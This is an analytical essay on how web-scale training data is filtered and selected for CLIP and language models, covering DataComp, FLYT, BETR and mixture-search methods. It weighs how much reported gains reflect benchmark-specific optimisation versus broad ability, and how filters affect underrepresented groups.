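To guard against contamination, DataComp's rules forbid running any code on the test images or letting the choice of data depend on them. Entrants may use the class labels and training sets of the same tasks, so they can target ImageNet by searching captions for one of its categories, such as "triceratops". They may not examine a model's predictions on the test images, even in aggregate. Taken literally, this would stop them from comparing filters by benchmark score, but published entries make such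 comparisons and use them to set thresholds.

### Filtering by CLIP score

Most web images come with alt text, which websites supply for people who cannot see the picture. Much of it is useless as a caption because website owners leave it vague or write it to rank higher in search results. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Agnew and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard remedy, which is to compute the cosine similarity of each image and its text with an existing CLIP model and keep only the pairs above a threshold. LAION-400M, an early public dataset, used a threshold of 0.3. Gadre and colleagues kept the top 30% of pairs, which put the threshold at 0.243 for the larger of the two OpenAI models they used and 0.281 for the smaller.

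At medium scale, this filter raised ImageNet accuracy from 17.6% to 27.3% and the 38-test average from 25.8% to 32.8%. Random subsets didn't produce this gain, so it came from the choice of pairs. Gadre and colleagues also tried stricter and looser thresholds, and both did worse than keeping about 30% of the pairs.

One reason for the decline at strict thresholds is that CLIP can read, so images of caption text get very high scores, as in the earlier example of extremal Goodhart. Yu, Tian and colleagues (2023), a ByteDance team that entered the contest, addressed this in *The Devil is in the Details* by flipping each image left to right before scoring it, which makes the words hard for CLIP to read but leaves the objects recognisable. Another reason is that a strict filter leaves fewer pairs, so the model trains on each one more often, and the best threshold depends on the length of training.

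### Filters built around ImageNet

A CLIP score measures how well an image and its text match, but not whether the image is worth including. Gadre and colleagues added a second filter to select images by their content. They kept images with English captions of reasonable length, grouped them into 100,000 clusters by similarity, found the nearest cluster for each ImageNet training photograph, and discarded the clusters that were not nearest to any of these photographs. Their best training set contains the image-text pairs that pass both filters. The table shows scores in per cent.

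| Pool | ImageNet: CLIP score only | ImageNet: both filters | Average: CLIP score only | Average: both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 million | 5.1 | 3.9 | 17.3 | 14.4 |
| 128 million | 27.3 | 29.7 | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| 1.28 billion | 57.8 | 63.1 | 52.9 | 53.7 |
| 12.8 billion | 76.4 | 79.2 | 65.0 | 66.3 |

The average overstates how much the gains carry over to other tasks, because ImageNet and its six variants make up seven of the 38 tests. On the other 31, the average score fell by about a quarter of a percentage point at medium scale, barely changed at the next scale, and rose by about 1 pp at the largest. Only the last change is large enough to stand out from ordinary variation between training runs. That gain is a real benefit, and it came from a filter that selects only for resemblance to ImageNet. The comparison also mixes the effect of choosing different images with the effect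 of training on fewer, since the second filter cuts the medium training set from 38 million pairs to 14 million.

Over all their experiments, Gadre and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between ImageNet accuracy and the average score across the tests. But their models ranged from nearly useless to very good, and almost any two measures of quality rise together over such a range. The correlation is therefore little help in deciding whether ImageNet accuracy alone can be used to choose between two good filters. For some individual tests, the correlation with ImageNet accuracy was negative.

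Data filtering networks, which Alex Fang and colleagues introduced in 2023, use benchmark training data to train the scoring model itself. *Filter Like You Test* (Shechter and Carmon, 2025) describes the process as starting from OpenAI's CLIP, continuing training on a private collection of about 350 million high-quality pairs, and then fine-tuning on the training sets of ImageNet, COCO and Flickr30k, which all have test sets in the DataComp suite. The resulting model scores the pool in the usual way. At medium scale, its selection gave 37.1% on ImageNet and 37.3% on average, compared with 29.7% and 32.8% for the best baseline from Gadre and colleagues.

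Either the private data or the fine-tuning could have produced that gain. Shechter and Carmon isolated the benchmarks' contribution by rebuilding the network with public data and testing it before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the filter on the three training sets raised ImageNet accuracy from 29.7% to 34.2%, while the average rose a third as much, from 33.3% to 34.8%. The improvement does not seem to come simply from the filter becoming a better classifier, because Yu and colleagues got no better training set when they filtered with a much stronger CLIP model.

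### Digit images and the average of 38 tests

Because the average gives every test equal weight, a team can also look for tests that are easy to improve. Yu and colleagues noticed that models trained on the baseline datasets did poorly on MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street). They suspected that CLIP-score filtering had removed most images containing digits, so they used BLIP-2, a vision-language model, to search the whole pool for such images. They then added 1.6 million of them, about 1.3% of the training data.

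Accuracy on the two digit-recognition tests rose from 12.2%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing, to 30.4%. That gain alone would have raised the 38-test average by almost a full percentage point, but the average rose only from 35.9% to 36.2%, so the other 36 tests must have lost about 0.7 points each on average. ImageNet accuracy fell by 1.1 points, and scores on its variants and the retrieval tests fell too. Yu and colleagues attribute such losses to the fixed budget, in which images for one task displace images for another.

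Reading digits is a useful skill that an earlier filter had probably removed by accident, so this is very different from teaching a model to game a test. Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on what the model is for. The average is a poor guide to whether it was, because it rose even though performance fell overall across 36 of its 38 parts. The team reported no digit tests outside the suite, so it is also unknown how far the new skill extends to price tags or electricity meters.

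The same team made the contest's most careful measurement of how much scores vary between training runs. The official training code fixes the random seed, but models trained twice on the same data got noticeably different scores. Yu and colleagues attribute part of the variation to tests where models do little better than chance, such as counting the objects in computer-generated scenes. They trained at least ten models for each version of their filter and reported the mean. The standard deviation of the 38-test average was between 0.26 and 0.40 percentage points.

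The best of the ten or more runs beat the mean by 0.5 to 0.9 pp, depending on the filter. That is somewhat more than the 0.4 to 0.6 pp expected from picking the best of ten normally distributed results. Two of the last three steps in the team's pipeline raised the mean by less than the gap between an average run and the best one. An entrant who ran each filter only once could easily have kept a useless step or dropped a good one. Yu and colleagues also found that solutions they developed on the medium pool gave inconsistent results on the next larger one.

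### FLYT learns from the ImageNet training set

All of these filters rest on someone's guess about which images will help. FLYT, short for Filter Like You Test, replaces the guess with a calculation. Shechter and Carmon train a scoring model to estimate how useful each web pair is for training, and they define usefulness by the effect on ImageNet. One training step works like this:

1. The scoring model gives each pair in a batch a score s. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one: wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ).
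2. A second model, an ordinary CLIP, takes one training step on the batch, in which pairs with larger weights count for more. In the simplest case its parameters change from θ to θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ, w), where L is the weighted training error and η the learning rate.
3. The updated CLIP classifies a batch of photographs from the ImageNet training set, which yields an error.
4. That error depends on θ′, which depends on the weights, which depend on the scoring model. The chain rule therefore shows how to adjust the scoring model so that the error would have been smaller.

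After 5,000 such steps, the scoring model rates the whole pool. Selecting data by these ratings alone gave 31.6% on ImageNet and 32.3% on average, about the same as the best baseline from Gadre and colleagues. The big gains came from two additions. Shechter and Carmon used the same procedure to learn weights for 12 scores, including CLIP scores, their rebuilt filtering network and FLYT itself. They then drew pairs at random, favoring those with higher combined scores, rather than keeping the top fifth of the pool. Each time they drew a pair, they lowered its score by a fixed penalty. Some pairs appeared in the training set 56 times.

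In the version published at NeurIPS 2025, Shechter and Carmon report 40.1% on ImageNet and 37.7% on average, which is 5.5 and 0.4 percentage points better than earlier methods that used only public resources. This looks like a clear case of Goodhart's law, since nearly all of the gain is on the one benchmark used to compute the gradients.

But each figure compares FLYT with the best earlier score on that measure, and the two best scores may come from different methods. Comparing FLYT with one method at a time is fairer. The table gives results, in per cent, from an earlier version of the paper. The training sets in the last three rows are Shechter and Carmon's own selections, and the others follow other researchers' methods. Every model trained on pairs from the 119 million in the medium pool that Shechter and Carmon could still download.

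| Training set | ImageNet | ImageNet variants | Retrieval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegCLIPLoss (corrected CLIP score plus likeness to ImageNet) | 33.3 | 27.3 | 25.1 | 35.2 |
| Filtering network rebuilt with public data | 34.2 | 27.4 | 29.0 | 34.8 |
| Best earlier combination, partly from private data | 38.1 | 31.0 | 28.4 | 37.8 |
| FLYT mix, top fifth | 35.9 | 29.4 | 31.0 | 37.1 |
| FLYT mix, sampled with penalty 0.15 | 40.1 | 31.1 | 29.2 | 37.5 |
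| FLYT mix, sampled with penalty 0.25 | 39.5 | 30.9 | 31.0 | 37.8 |

FLYT beats each of the two public methods in the table by 5 to 7 pp on ImageNet and by more than 2 pp on the average, so the headline figure of 0.4 pp understates how broad the improvement is. It beats the best earlier combination by up to 2.0 pp on ImageNet but does no better on the average.

The ImageNet variants help show whether this is over-optimisation or only a narrower aim. If FLYT had made the model better at recognising ImageNet's categories, accuracy on the variants should have risen too. From NegCLIPLoss to the best earlier combination, accuracy rose by 4.8 pp on ImageNet and 3.7 pp on the variants. From that combination to FLYT with the smaller penalty, the gains were 2.0 pp and 0.1 pp. Switching from the top fifth to sampling shows a milder version of the same pattern, with gains of 4.2 pp on ImageNet and 1.7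 pp on the variants. These look like single runs, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but some of the last few points of ImageNet accuracy seem to be specific to ImageNet's own photographs.

Other evidence favours the narrower aim. A larger repetition penalty spreads training over more distinct pairs (29.4 million instead of 25.7 million), which lowers ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 pp and raises the average by 0.3 pp. The gain in the average is within the noise, but Shechter and Carmon saw the same trade-off when they compared keeping a tenth of the pool with keeping a fifth. They plotted both scores for a range of penalties. This plot is close to the missing curve for data selection, except that the average was not a held-out measure. The average never fell back to the level of the public methods in the table, as it might have if they had tuned far past the peak.

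Shechter and Carmon directly tested whether widening the target improves the average by training the basic scoring model on the training sets of 22 DataComp tasks instead of ImageNet's alone. ImageNet accuracy was 31.5% with the 22 tasks and 31.3% with ImageNet alone, and the average was 33.0% both times. The comparison is largely inconclusive because ImageNet still supplied most of the two million examples. When they gave all 22 tasks equal weight, ImageNet accuracy fell to 27.4% and the average fell to 31.1%. They suspect that the model saw the smallest training sets, some with barely a thousand examples, far too often.

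The ImageNet gain also appeared in another pool, so luck can't explain it. Shechter and Carmon did not use the smallest pool until the end of the project, when they applied the same mixing weights to it and adjusted only the penalty. ImageNet accuracy reached 8.0%, against 6.4% for the best earlier entry. The average again improved much less, reaching 18.5% against 18.2%.

### Filters without ImageNet labels

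If a filter owes part of its lead to ImageNet, a filter that has never seen ImageNet should score lower than it on ImageNet but about as well on other tasks. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) provide such a comparison in *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data*. Their filter, UniFilter, is a small vision-language model that grades captions and illustrated documents from 0 to 3. To train it, they had Claude 3 Sonnet write text for real web images at four levels of quality, from irrelevant to detailed and accurate. They also added 4,000 good captions from COCO and Flickr, so UniFilter was not wholly independent of the DataComp suite.

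On the medium pool, the data filtering network led UniFilter by 34.4% to 29.8% on ImageNet, but by only 34.5% to 34.3% on the average of all 38 tests. UniFilter did better on 19 of them. It trailed most on Oxford Pets, a test of cat and dog breeds, where it scored 38.0% against 52.5%. That gap adds 0.38 percentage points to the network's average lead, almost twice the lead itself, so UniFilter was slightly ahead on average over the other 37 tests.

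Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect that the network's private training data contained many breed names. ImageNet's hundred or so dog breeds could also have contributed, since fine-tuning would have led the network to favour captions that name them. Either way, matching breed names to pictures is a real but specialised skill.

A more telling comparison took place outside the suite. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained vision-language models on the caption data that each filter had selected, keeping 30% of the pool in both cases, and tested them on five sets of questions about images. The model trained on UniFilter's selection did better on all five, averaging 31.3 against 28.7, even though UniFilter had trailed by 4.6 pp on ImageNet. A ranking of filters by ImageNet accuracy can therefore reverse when the data is used to train a different kind of model. The comparison comes from UniFilter's developers,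 and it doesn't isolate the effect of ImageNet, because one filter judges captions with a vision-language model and the other with a CLIP model.

*Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues, 2026) trains its own CLIP as the filter, without benchmark data or a pretrained CLIP. The new CLIP starts training on the whole pool. After each round it scores every pair, and the top 30% count double in the next round. On the smallest pool, with eight times the usual amount of training, a model trained from scratch on the final mixture reached 9.9% on ImageNet and 19.7% on average, compared with 9.0% and 19.0% for the unfiltered pool. A similar mixture filtered with OpenAI's CLIP gave 9.8% and 19.6%, so at this scale OpenAI's much larger training effort did not improve selection. Training only on the pairs that OpenAI's CLIP selected,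 without the rest of the pool, lowered the scores to 7.3% and 17.3%.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues ran three seeds for each setting and found a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point on the average but only about 0.1 points on ImageNet. At this scale, a team could detect a half-point improvement on ImageNet but would miss one in the average. This gives teams a practical reason, besides ImageNet's prestige, to base decisions on it.

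### Whose images the filter removes

A filter can also make a model lose abilities that barely affect its average score. Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from rich and poor homes around the world, is only one of the 38 tests in the DataComp suite.

Hong and colleagues examined what CLIP-score filtering removes. They applied the standard filter to the smallest pool, which kept 3.84 million of its 12.8 million pairs, and compared the pass rates for different groups of people. Because the pool doesn't record who appears in an image or who wrote its caption, they inferred this from keywords, language detection, web addresses and Amazon's face-analysis software, all of which make errors.

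The clearest result is that English captions passed more often than captions in other languages. In a random sample of 100,000 captions, 35.5% were in English, and 48% of those passed. With an overall pass rate of 30%, English would make up about 57% of the remaining captions, and only about a fifth of the captions in other languages would pass. This is expected, because CLIP learned from English text. Among the other languages, Spanish, Dutch and French had the highest pass rates. Pairs from non-Western websites passed less often than pairs from Western ones.

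Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed much less often than captions that mentioned other identities. Among about 11,000 images with a single face, the software labelled 42% more faces male than female before filtering, and 64% more afterwards. Images of older women passed less often than those of older men, as did images of younger men compared with those of younger women. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, because groups that were already scarce became scarcer. The pattern didn't fully hold when they grouped faces by race. Images in the Asian group passed least often, followed by those in the white group, and images in the Black group passed most often.

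Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some groups may appear more often on websites with careful alt text, so these differences don't prove that CLIP's scores depend on the people in the pictures. They also didn't train any models on the filtered data, so their audit shows what the filter removed but not how much this harms a model.

### Serving ImageNet and the rest of the world

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained models to test a different filter, one that keeps only English captions. Many curators apply this filter directly, and the audit by Hong and colleagues suggests that filtering by CLIP score has a weaker form of the same effect. Pouget's team used SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP, and trained each model on 10 billion examples. They trained some models only on pairs with English captions, and others on pairs from the whole web with every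 caption machine-translated into English. The table shows mean accuracy in per cent over three seeds.

| Test | English captions only | Whole web, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street: household objects | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| Google Landmarks: landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8 | 49.5 |
| GeoDE: everyday objects from six world regions | 91.8 | 92.8 |
| MaRVL: concepts chosen by speakers of five languages | 68.3 | 70.0 |
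| ImageNet | 70.4 | 68.2 |
| COCO: find the caption for an image | 59.3 | 54.0 |
| COCO: find the image for a caption | 42.9 | 37.8 |

All seven differences are statistically significant. A team that evaluated only on ImageNet and COCO would have adopted the English filter, even though it made the model worse at recognising landmarks and household goods elsewhere. The filter reduced accuracy most for poorer households. On Dollar Street, the English-only model got 29.9% right for households living on up to $200 a month and 62.4% for the richest group, a gap of 32.5 percentage points. The gap for the whole-web model was 27.4 points.

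Pouget and colleagues also tried a similarity filter, using an image-text model trained on worldwide data to remove about 60% of the pairs. Models trained on the translated data still scored higher on Dollar Street, landmarks and GeoDE, and lower on ImageNet and COCO.

A held-out test can miss the same differences as the tests it is meant to check. In the study, the models did not differ significantly on Crossmodal-3600 with English or translated captions, even though the benchmark seems ideal for measuring geographic breadth, with photographs from 36 language regions and captions by native speakers. Pouget and colleagues looked at the photographs and concluded that tourists had probably taken most of those from outside the West, including the 100 from the Arab world, 12 of which showed cars.

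The two goals conflict, but less than they appear to in the table. Pouget and colleagues trained a model on translated worldwide data for five-sixths of the run and on English pairs for the last sixth. It scored 70.3% on ImageNet, within a tenth of a point of the English-only models, and 45.9% on landmarks, 2.1 points above them. Mixing the two kinds of data throughout, with five parts English to one part worldwide, gave 70.3% and 46.4%. Both methods preserved ImageNet accuracy and achieved more than a third of the available gain on landmarks. Getting the rest of that gain lowered ImageNet accuracy. A mixture with the proportions reversed reached 49.7% on landmarks but only 68.9% on ImageNet. The order of training also mattered, since models that began with English data and finished with worldwide data never exceeded 68.5% on ImageNet.

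In the DataComp setting, *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) reports that, with a fixed computing budget, the best training set with translated captions beat a filtered set of the original captions by 2.0% on ImageNet and by 1.1 pp on the average of 38 tests. There was also a gain of 4.2% on GeoDE, and of 5.5% for images from Africa.

Translation was associated with higher ImageNet accuracy here but lower accuracy in the experiments by Pouget and colleagues. The results may differ because of what the added pairs replaced. A CLIP filter trained on English rejects many good pairs only because their captions are in other languages, and translation helps those pairs get through the filter. DataComp's medium pool is so small that a filtered dataset repeats each pair several times during training, so a newly admitted good pair mostly replaces a repetition. Pouget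 and colleagues used a far larger collection, in which worldwide pairs were more likely to replace English pairs that the model had not yet been trained on.

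## Choosing pretraining data by its likeness to benchmarks

Shechter and Carmon built FLYT to select images for their effect on ImageNet performance, but judged it partly by an average that includes ImageNet. A cleaner experiment would target one set of benchmarks and measure the results on another. David Mizrahi and nine colleagues at Apple published such an experiment, using only text, in July 2025 in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), selects pretraining documents by how closely they resemble benchmark questions. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training.

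Mizrahi and colleagues argue that developers of text filters already aim at benchmarks, but less openly. They mainly compare BETR with DCLM-Baseline, a classifier that favours web pages resembling simple explanations from Reddit or answers in a collection of instructions. Its developers chose these two kinds of text by trying many candidates and checking benchmark scores.

### How BETR ranks documents

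BETR works in five steps:

1. It joins each benchmark training example's question, answer and any explanation into one short document. An embedding model converts these documents, along with ten million documents sampled from a web crawl, into lists of numbers. Similar texts get similar lists.
2. For each benchmark example, it ranks the ten million web documents by similarity.
3. It scores each web document by the best rank it achieved for any example. If rᵢⱼ is the rank of document j for example i, the score is Sⱼ = maxᵢ v(rᵢⱼ), where v is a function that gives better ranks higher values.
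4. It trains a simple classifier, which looks only at words and word pairs, to tell the top tenth of these documents from the rest.
5. It runs the classifier on the whole crawl and keeps the highest-scoring documents, up to a tenth of the text.

The classifier saves computation because the ten million documents are less than 0.1% of the crawl. A document usually reached the top tenth only if it was among the 200 nearest to at least one of the more than 14,000 benchmark examples. Even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to their nearest example, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5 (identical texts score 1).

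In trials with a 7-billion-parameter model, using the best rank gave an average of 62.2% on the ten targeted benchmarks, while favouring documents fairly close to many examples gave 58.2%. Mizrahi and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate benchmark questions from web pages. It was 99.5% accurate, but the pages it selected gave an average of only 59.7%. The researchers suspect that the task was so easy that the classifier learned little about which pages are useful.

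In a check for contamination, removing passages that overlapped with test questions changed the average score from 62.5% to 62.3%, and using the test questions themselves as targets gave 62.4%. These differences are within the noise, since the average had a standard deviation of 0.24 percentage points over ten training runs. BETR's gains therefore come from documents that resemble the benchmarks, not from copied questions.

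### Gains on the targeted benchmarks

The ten targeted benchmarks, called Core, include school science questions, trivia, common-sense completions of everyday situations, and MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. Mizrahi and colleagues built 11 datasets from two web crawls, DCLM-RefinedWeb and Nemotron-CC, and trained 53 models on each dataset. The models had between 50 million and 6.6 billion parameters, and each took between about 10^19 and 10^22 arithmetic operations (FLOPs) to train.

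To compare datasets at any budget, they first fitted a curve for each benchmark:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L measures how badly the model predicts the correct answers, N is the model's number of parameters, and D is the amount of training text in tokens (words or parts of words). The other symbols are constants, including E, the error that would remain with unlimited N and D. A second, S-shaped curve converts L into accuracy.

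They calculated compute multipliers from these curves. A multiplier of 2 means a model trained on the new data needs half as much computation to reach the same score. BETR's multiplier was 2.1 over DCLM-Baseline and 4.7 over unfiltered text. The 2.1 combines multipliers of 1.8 on DCLM-RefinedWeb and 2.5 on Nemotron-CC. On each crawl, BETR beat the existing filters on nine of the ten benchmarks. The exception was MMLU on one crawl and WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, on the other.

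In points, the gains look smaller. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from DCLM-RefinedWeb averaged 66.5% with BETR and 64.8% with DCLM-Baseline.

### Each target tested on both sets

Mizrahi and colleagues call this approach evaluation-aware targeting, because the data is chosen to resemble the benchmarks used to evaluate the model. In evaluation-blind targeting, they used BETR to select data resembling 39 other benchmarks, called Noncore, and kept the original ten for testing. The 39 include arithmetic, logic puzzles, reading comprehension and legal reasoning. The table gives average scores in per cent for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

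| Training data | RefinedWeb: Core | RefinedWeb: Noncore | Nemotron-CC: Core | Nemotron-CC: Noncore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.9 | 45.0 |
| Nemotron-CC's high-quality subset | – | – | 65.7 | 47.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 | 65.9 | 50.4 |
| BETR targeting Core | 66.5 | 44.2 | 67.5 | 48.5 |
| BETR targeting Noncore | 65.0 | 46.4 | 66.6 | 50.6 |

Targeting Core beat DCLM-Baseline by 1.7 and 1.6 percentage points on Core but trailed it by 2.1 and 1.9 points on Noncore. A team that looked only at Core would have picked the worse filter for the other 39 tests. Mizrahi and colleagues call this an example of Goodhart's law.

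How much of the gain carried over to the held-out Noncore tests depends on the comparison. Relative to unfiltered RefinedWeb text, targeting Core added 3.2 pp on Core and nothing on Noncore. On Nemotron-CC, it added 2.6 pp on Core and 3.5 pp on Noncore. The held-out average was no lower than without filtering in either case, so the loss of broader ability appears only in comparison with a better general filter.

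The Noncore average on RefinedWeb was unchanged because gains in four of the five categories offset a loss in the fifth. Language understanding rose the most, from 44.2% to 47.7%. Symbolic problem solving, which covers arithmetic and logic and accounts for 15 of the 39 tests, fell from 22.5% to 20.8%. None of the Core benchmarks is devoted to arithmetic, so BETR was unlikely to favor documents that teach it. The drop looks more like the result of a narrow set of target benchmarks than of a model learning tricks for particular tests.

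Targeting Noncore beat DCLM-Baseline on the held-out Core tests, by 0.7 pp with Nemotron-CC and by 0.2 pp with RefinedWeb, though the latter is within the noise. It also matched or slightly exceeded DCLM-Baseline on Noncore. This is good evidence that benchmark targeting can improve performance broadly when the targets are varied.

However, the Core tests were not completely isolated, because Mizrahi and colleagues had chosen BETR's embedding model and scoring rule by their effect on Core scores. Some Core and Noncore benchmarks are also closely related, such as Jeopardy and TriviaQA, which both use quiz questions. For Noncore, the researchers did not separate training examples from test examples when choosing targets, which could slightly inflate the model's scores there.

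Variety among the target benchmarks seems to matter more than adding a second one. When Mizrahi and colleagues added Noncore benchmarks to the target in random order, held-out Core scores stayed flat from one benchmark to five, then rose steadily as the number grew to 39. Overlap between datasets poorly predicted how similar the resulting models would be. BETR's two selections shared 47% of their documents but produced models with different strengths, while the Noncore selection and DCLM-Baseline shared only 32% and produced very similar scores.

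### Targeting one benchmark at a time

Mizrahi and colleagues also selected data for each of the ten Core benchmarks separately, and trained 7-billion-parameter models on 140 billion tokens. The data selected for a benchmark always gave the best score on that benchmark, or tied for best within the noise. Scores on related benchmarks often improved too. For example, selecting data for easy science questions raised the MMLU score from 27.4% with unfiltered text to 48.1%.

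Selecting data to match one benchmark could sharply lower scores on others. HellaSwag asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Targeting HellaSwag raised its score from 56.1% to 61.5% but cut the TriviaQA score from 33.7% to 15.6%. Five of the ten single-benchmark selections gave a lower Core average than unfiltered text. Targeting all ten benchmarks together gave an average of 62.3%, compared with 58.7% for the best single target and 56.0% without filtering.

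*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) describes another test of BETR, by researchers at ByteDance and two universities. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters and tested them on six benchmarks. On average, BETR scored 3.9 pp higher than random selection when they selected data separately for each benchmark, but 0.5 pp lower when they merged six smaller selections into one training set.

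That loss is weak evidence against joint targeting, because the researchers gave each benchmark a sixth of the budget and merged the selections without removing duplicates. Mizrahi and colleagues instead ranked documents against all the benchmarks together. The researchers were also promoting a rival method, which lost less from the same merging. Still, the comparison shows that a combined target can fail if implemented carelessly.

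### A short curve of targeted and held-out scores

The closest thing to the missing curve for data selection comes from Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*. They used a much cruder measure of likeness than BETR, based only on how often each word occurs:

H(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) log P(w)

Q(w) is the frequency of word w in the benchmarks, and P(w) is its frequency in the training text. H is low when words common in the benchmarks are also common in the training text. Kim and colleagues calculated how much removing each document would change H, then discarded the documents that raised H the most.

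One experiment targeted seven benchmarks, held out four others, and kept 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% or 20% of the documents. Models with 1.34 billion parameters were trained on 70 billion tokens from each selection, using three random seeds. On the DCLM text, the average score on the targeted benchmarks rose with every step toward stricter filtering, while the average on the held-out benchmarks fluctuated around its unfiltered value with no clear trend.

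The extra points were almost entirely specific to the targeted group, but stricter selection did not visibly lower the held-out average. In the reward-model curves, by contrast, the true score eventually fell. However, keeping a fifth of the documents amounts to only log 5, or 1.6 nats, of optimisation, so a decline might still appear under stronger selection.

### The best filter depends on the size of the run

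BETR also provides a clear example of the other proxy in data curation, the use of small training runs to predict large ones. Mizrahi and colleagues tried keeping 3%, 10%, 30% or all of the text in Nemotron-CC. At 10^20 FLOPs, the 3% selection gave the best Core average. At around 10^22 the best choice was 10%, and their curves predict that it will be 30% at 10^23. They summarise the trend with a formula:

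F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

F is the best percentage of text to keep, and C is the number of FLOPs. The formula gives 4% at 10^20 FLOPs and about 22% at 10^23, close to the nearest percentages tested. A team that tuned its filter at 10^20 and used it at 10^23 would therefore discard most of the text that the larger model could have used.

The predicted optimum depends on the crawl, and for RefinedWeb at 10^23 FLOPs it was only 10%. The optimum also changed more slowly when Mizrahi and colleagues kept the model at 6.6 billion parameters and increased only the amount of training text. The 30% figure is an extrapolation, because the largest runs used to fit the curves took about 6 × 10^21 FLOPs. They chose the best percentage by its effect on the targeted benchmarks, so the best one for held-out tests could be different.

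The best share of data to keep when training CLIP also depends on the length of training. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, tested this on DataComp's medium pool. When the model saw 32 million examples, keeping the 10–20% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores worked best, and keeping 40% worked worst. At 640 million examples, the order reversed.

They also tested the filter behind the LAION datasets, which kept about 10% of the pool. After 128 million training examples, filtering improved the average score on 18 tests by 7.5% compared with no filtering. Beyond 450 million examples, training on the unfiltered pool gave better results. By then, the model trained on filtered data had seen each pair more than 30 times.

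Goyal and colleagues explain the reversal by the falling value of repeated data. They model the error after n training examples as y = a·n^b + d, where b is negative and a larger negative value means faster learning. Each repetition moves b closer to zero:

bₖ₊₁ = b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

Here k is the number of times the model has already seen the data, and τ is the number of repetitions after which b halves. In the fits, after about four passes, the best tenth of the pool became less useful than the pairs ranked between 30% and 40% had been on first use.

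Repetition can't explain the result for BETR, because Mizrahi and colleagues never trained on the same selection twice within a run. They suggest that larger models can learn more from noisy but varied text. Whatever the cause, both experiments show that the data selection that works best at small scale may do worse than others when training is longer. A filter's rank at one of DataComp's scales is therefore limited evidence of its value elsewhere.

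Small runs can still help teams choose a data mixture if they account for scale. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, a 2025 paper by Apple researchers, describes curves that predict the loss of larger models from a few small runs. Teams can then use the curves to choose a mixture for the larger budget. The curves worked for text models and for models trained on images and text together. They help predict a large model's performance on a chosen target, but they don't show whether that target reflects broad ability.

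### MixAtlas

In 2026, several teams applied similar ideas to vision-language models (VLMs). *MixAtlas* (Wen, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) made the most explicit use of benchmark scores. The team worked on midtraining, a stage in which a VLM learns from high-resolution images and detailed annotations. They adjusted the data mixture in two separate ways rather than ranking individual examples.

One search set the proportions of five kinds of task, such as describing an image, reading the text in it or answering questions about it. The other set the proportions of ten groups of images, such as landscapes, sports, and charts and diagrams. A clustering algorithm formed these groups from CLIP's representations of the images.

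For each search, Wen and colleagues trained VLMs with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model on different mixtures. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts an untried mixture's benchmark average μ and the uncertainty σ of that prediction. They next tried the mixture with the highest μ + κσ, where the constant κ controls how much the search favours unfamiliar mixtures over ones it already predicts will score well. They limited the task search to 50 training runs and the image search to 200, then used the best mixtures to train 7-billion-parameter models.

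The best task mixture raised the average of one such model, Qwen2-7B, from 46.7 to 50.7, a reported gain of 8.5%. On the newer Qwen2.5-7B, the gain over the best competing mixture was 3.3%, from 52.5 to 54.3. Scores on document questions rose by almost eight points, but MMBench, a broad test of visual understanding that was also one of the targets, fell from 72.8 to 61.7. Maximising an average can raise the score on one target while lowering it on another, and a mixture chosen for a small model may not suit a newer, larger one.

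The reported gains for the image mixture were 17.6% on Qwen2-7B and 1.0% on Qwen2.5-7B, but these figures are doubtful. The mixture's scores on the two models differ by at most 0.1 points on seven of the ten benchmarks, which seems more likely to be an error in the tables than a coincidence. The uniform baselines in the two Qwen2-7B experiments also differ by 9.5 points, although both are described as giving equal weight to all tasks and image groups.

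Wen and colleagues held out no benchmarks and reported their final results on the same ten whose average their search had maximised. Training a new 7-billion-parameter model does not remove an advantage that is specific to those tests. Dividing the ten benchmarks into targeted and held-out groups, as DatologyAI did with those for its own pipeline, would have shown how much of the gain was general.

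### DecoupleMix

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DecoupleMix*, a ByteDance project, split the problem differently. They searched for the best proportions of broad categories, such as text recognition, mathematics and video, by changing one proportion at a time and keeping the value with the best validation score. Within each category, they used a formula to divide the budget among datasets:

maximise Σ wᵢ(αqᵢ + βdᵢ) + γH(w)

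The share of dataset i is wᵢ. Another AI model rates the dataset's quality, qᵢ, and difficulty, dᵢ, from 150 samples. The last term, the entropy H(w), is largest when all datasets have equal shares, so it discourages reliance on a few highly rated ones. The constants α, β and γ set the importance of each term.

With 2.5 billion training tokens, the full method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average over 16 benchmarks from the baseline's 56.6 to 58.2. The baseline pooled all datasets that had passed a quality filter and sampled them in proportion to their size. Xie and colleagues used the same recipe for a 32-billion-parameter model, whose average rose from 61.5 to 62.7. The recipe led on 13 of the 16 benchmarks, so its advantage in the small runs wasn't just luck.

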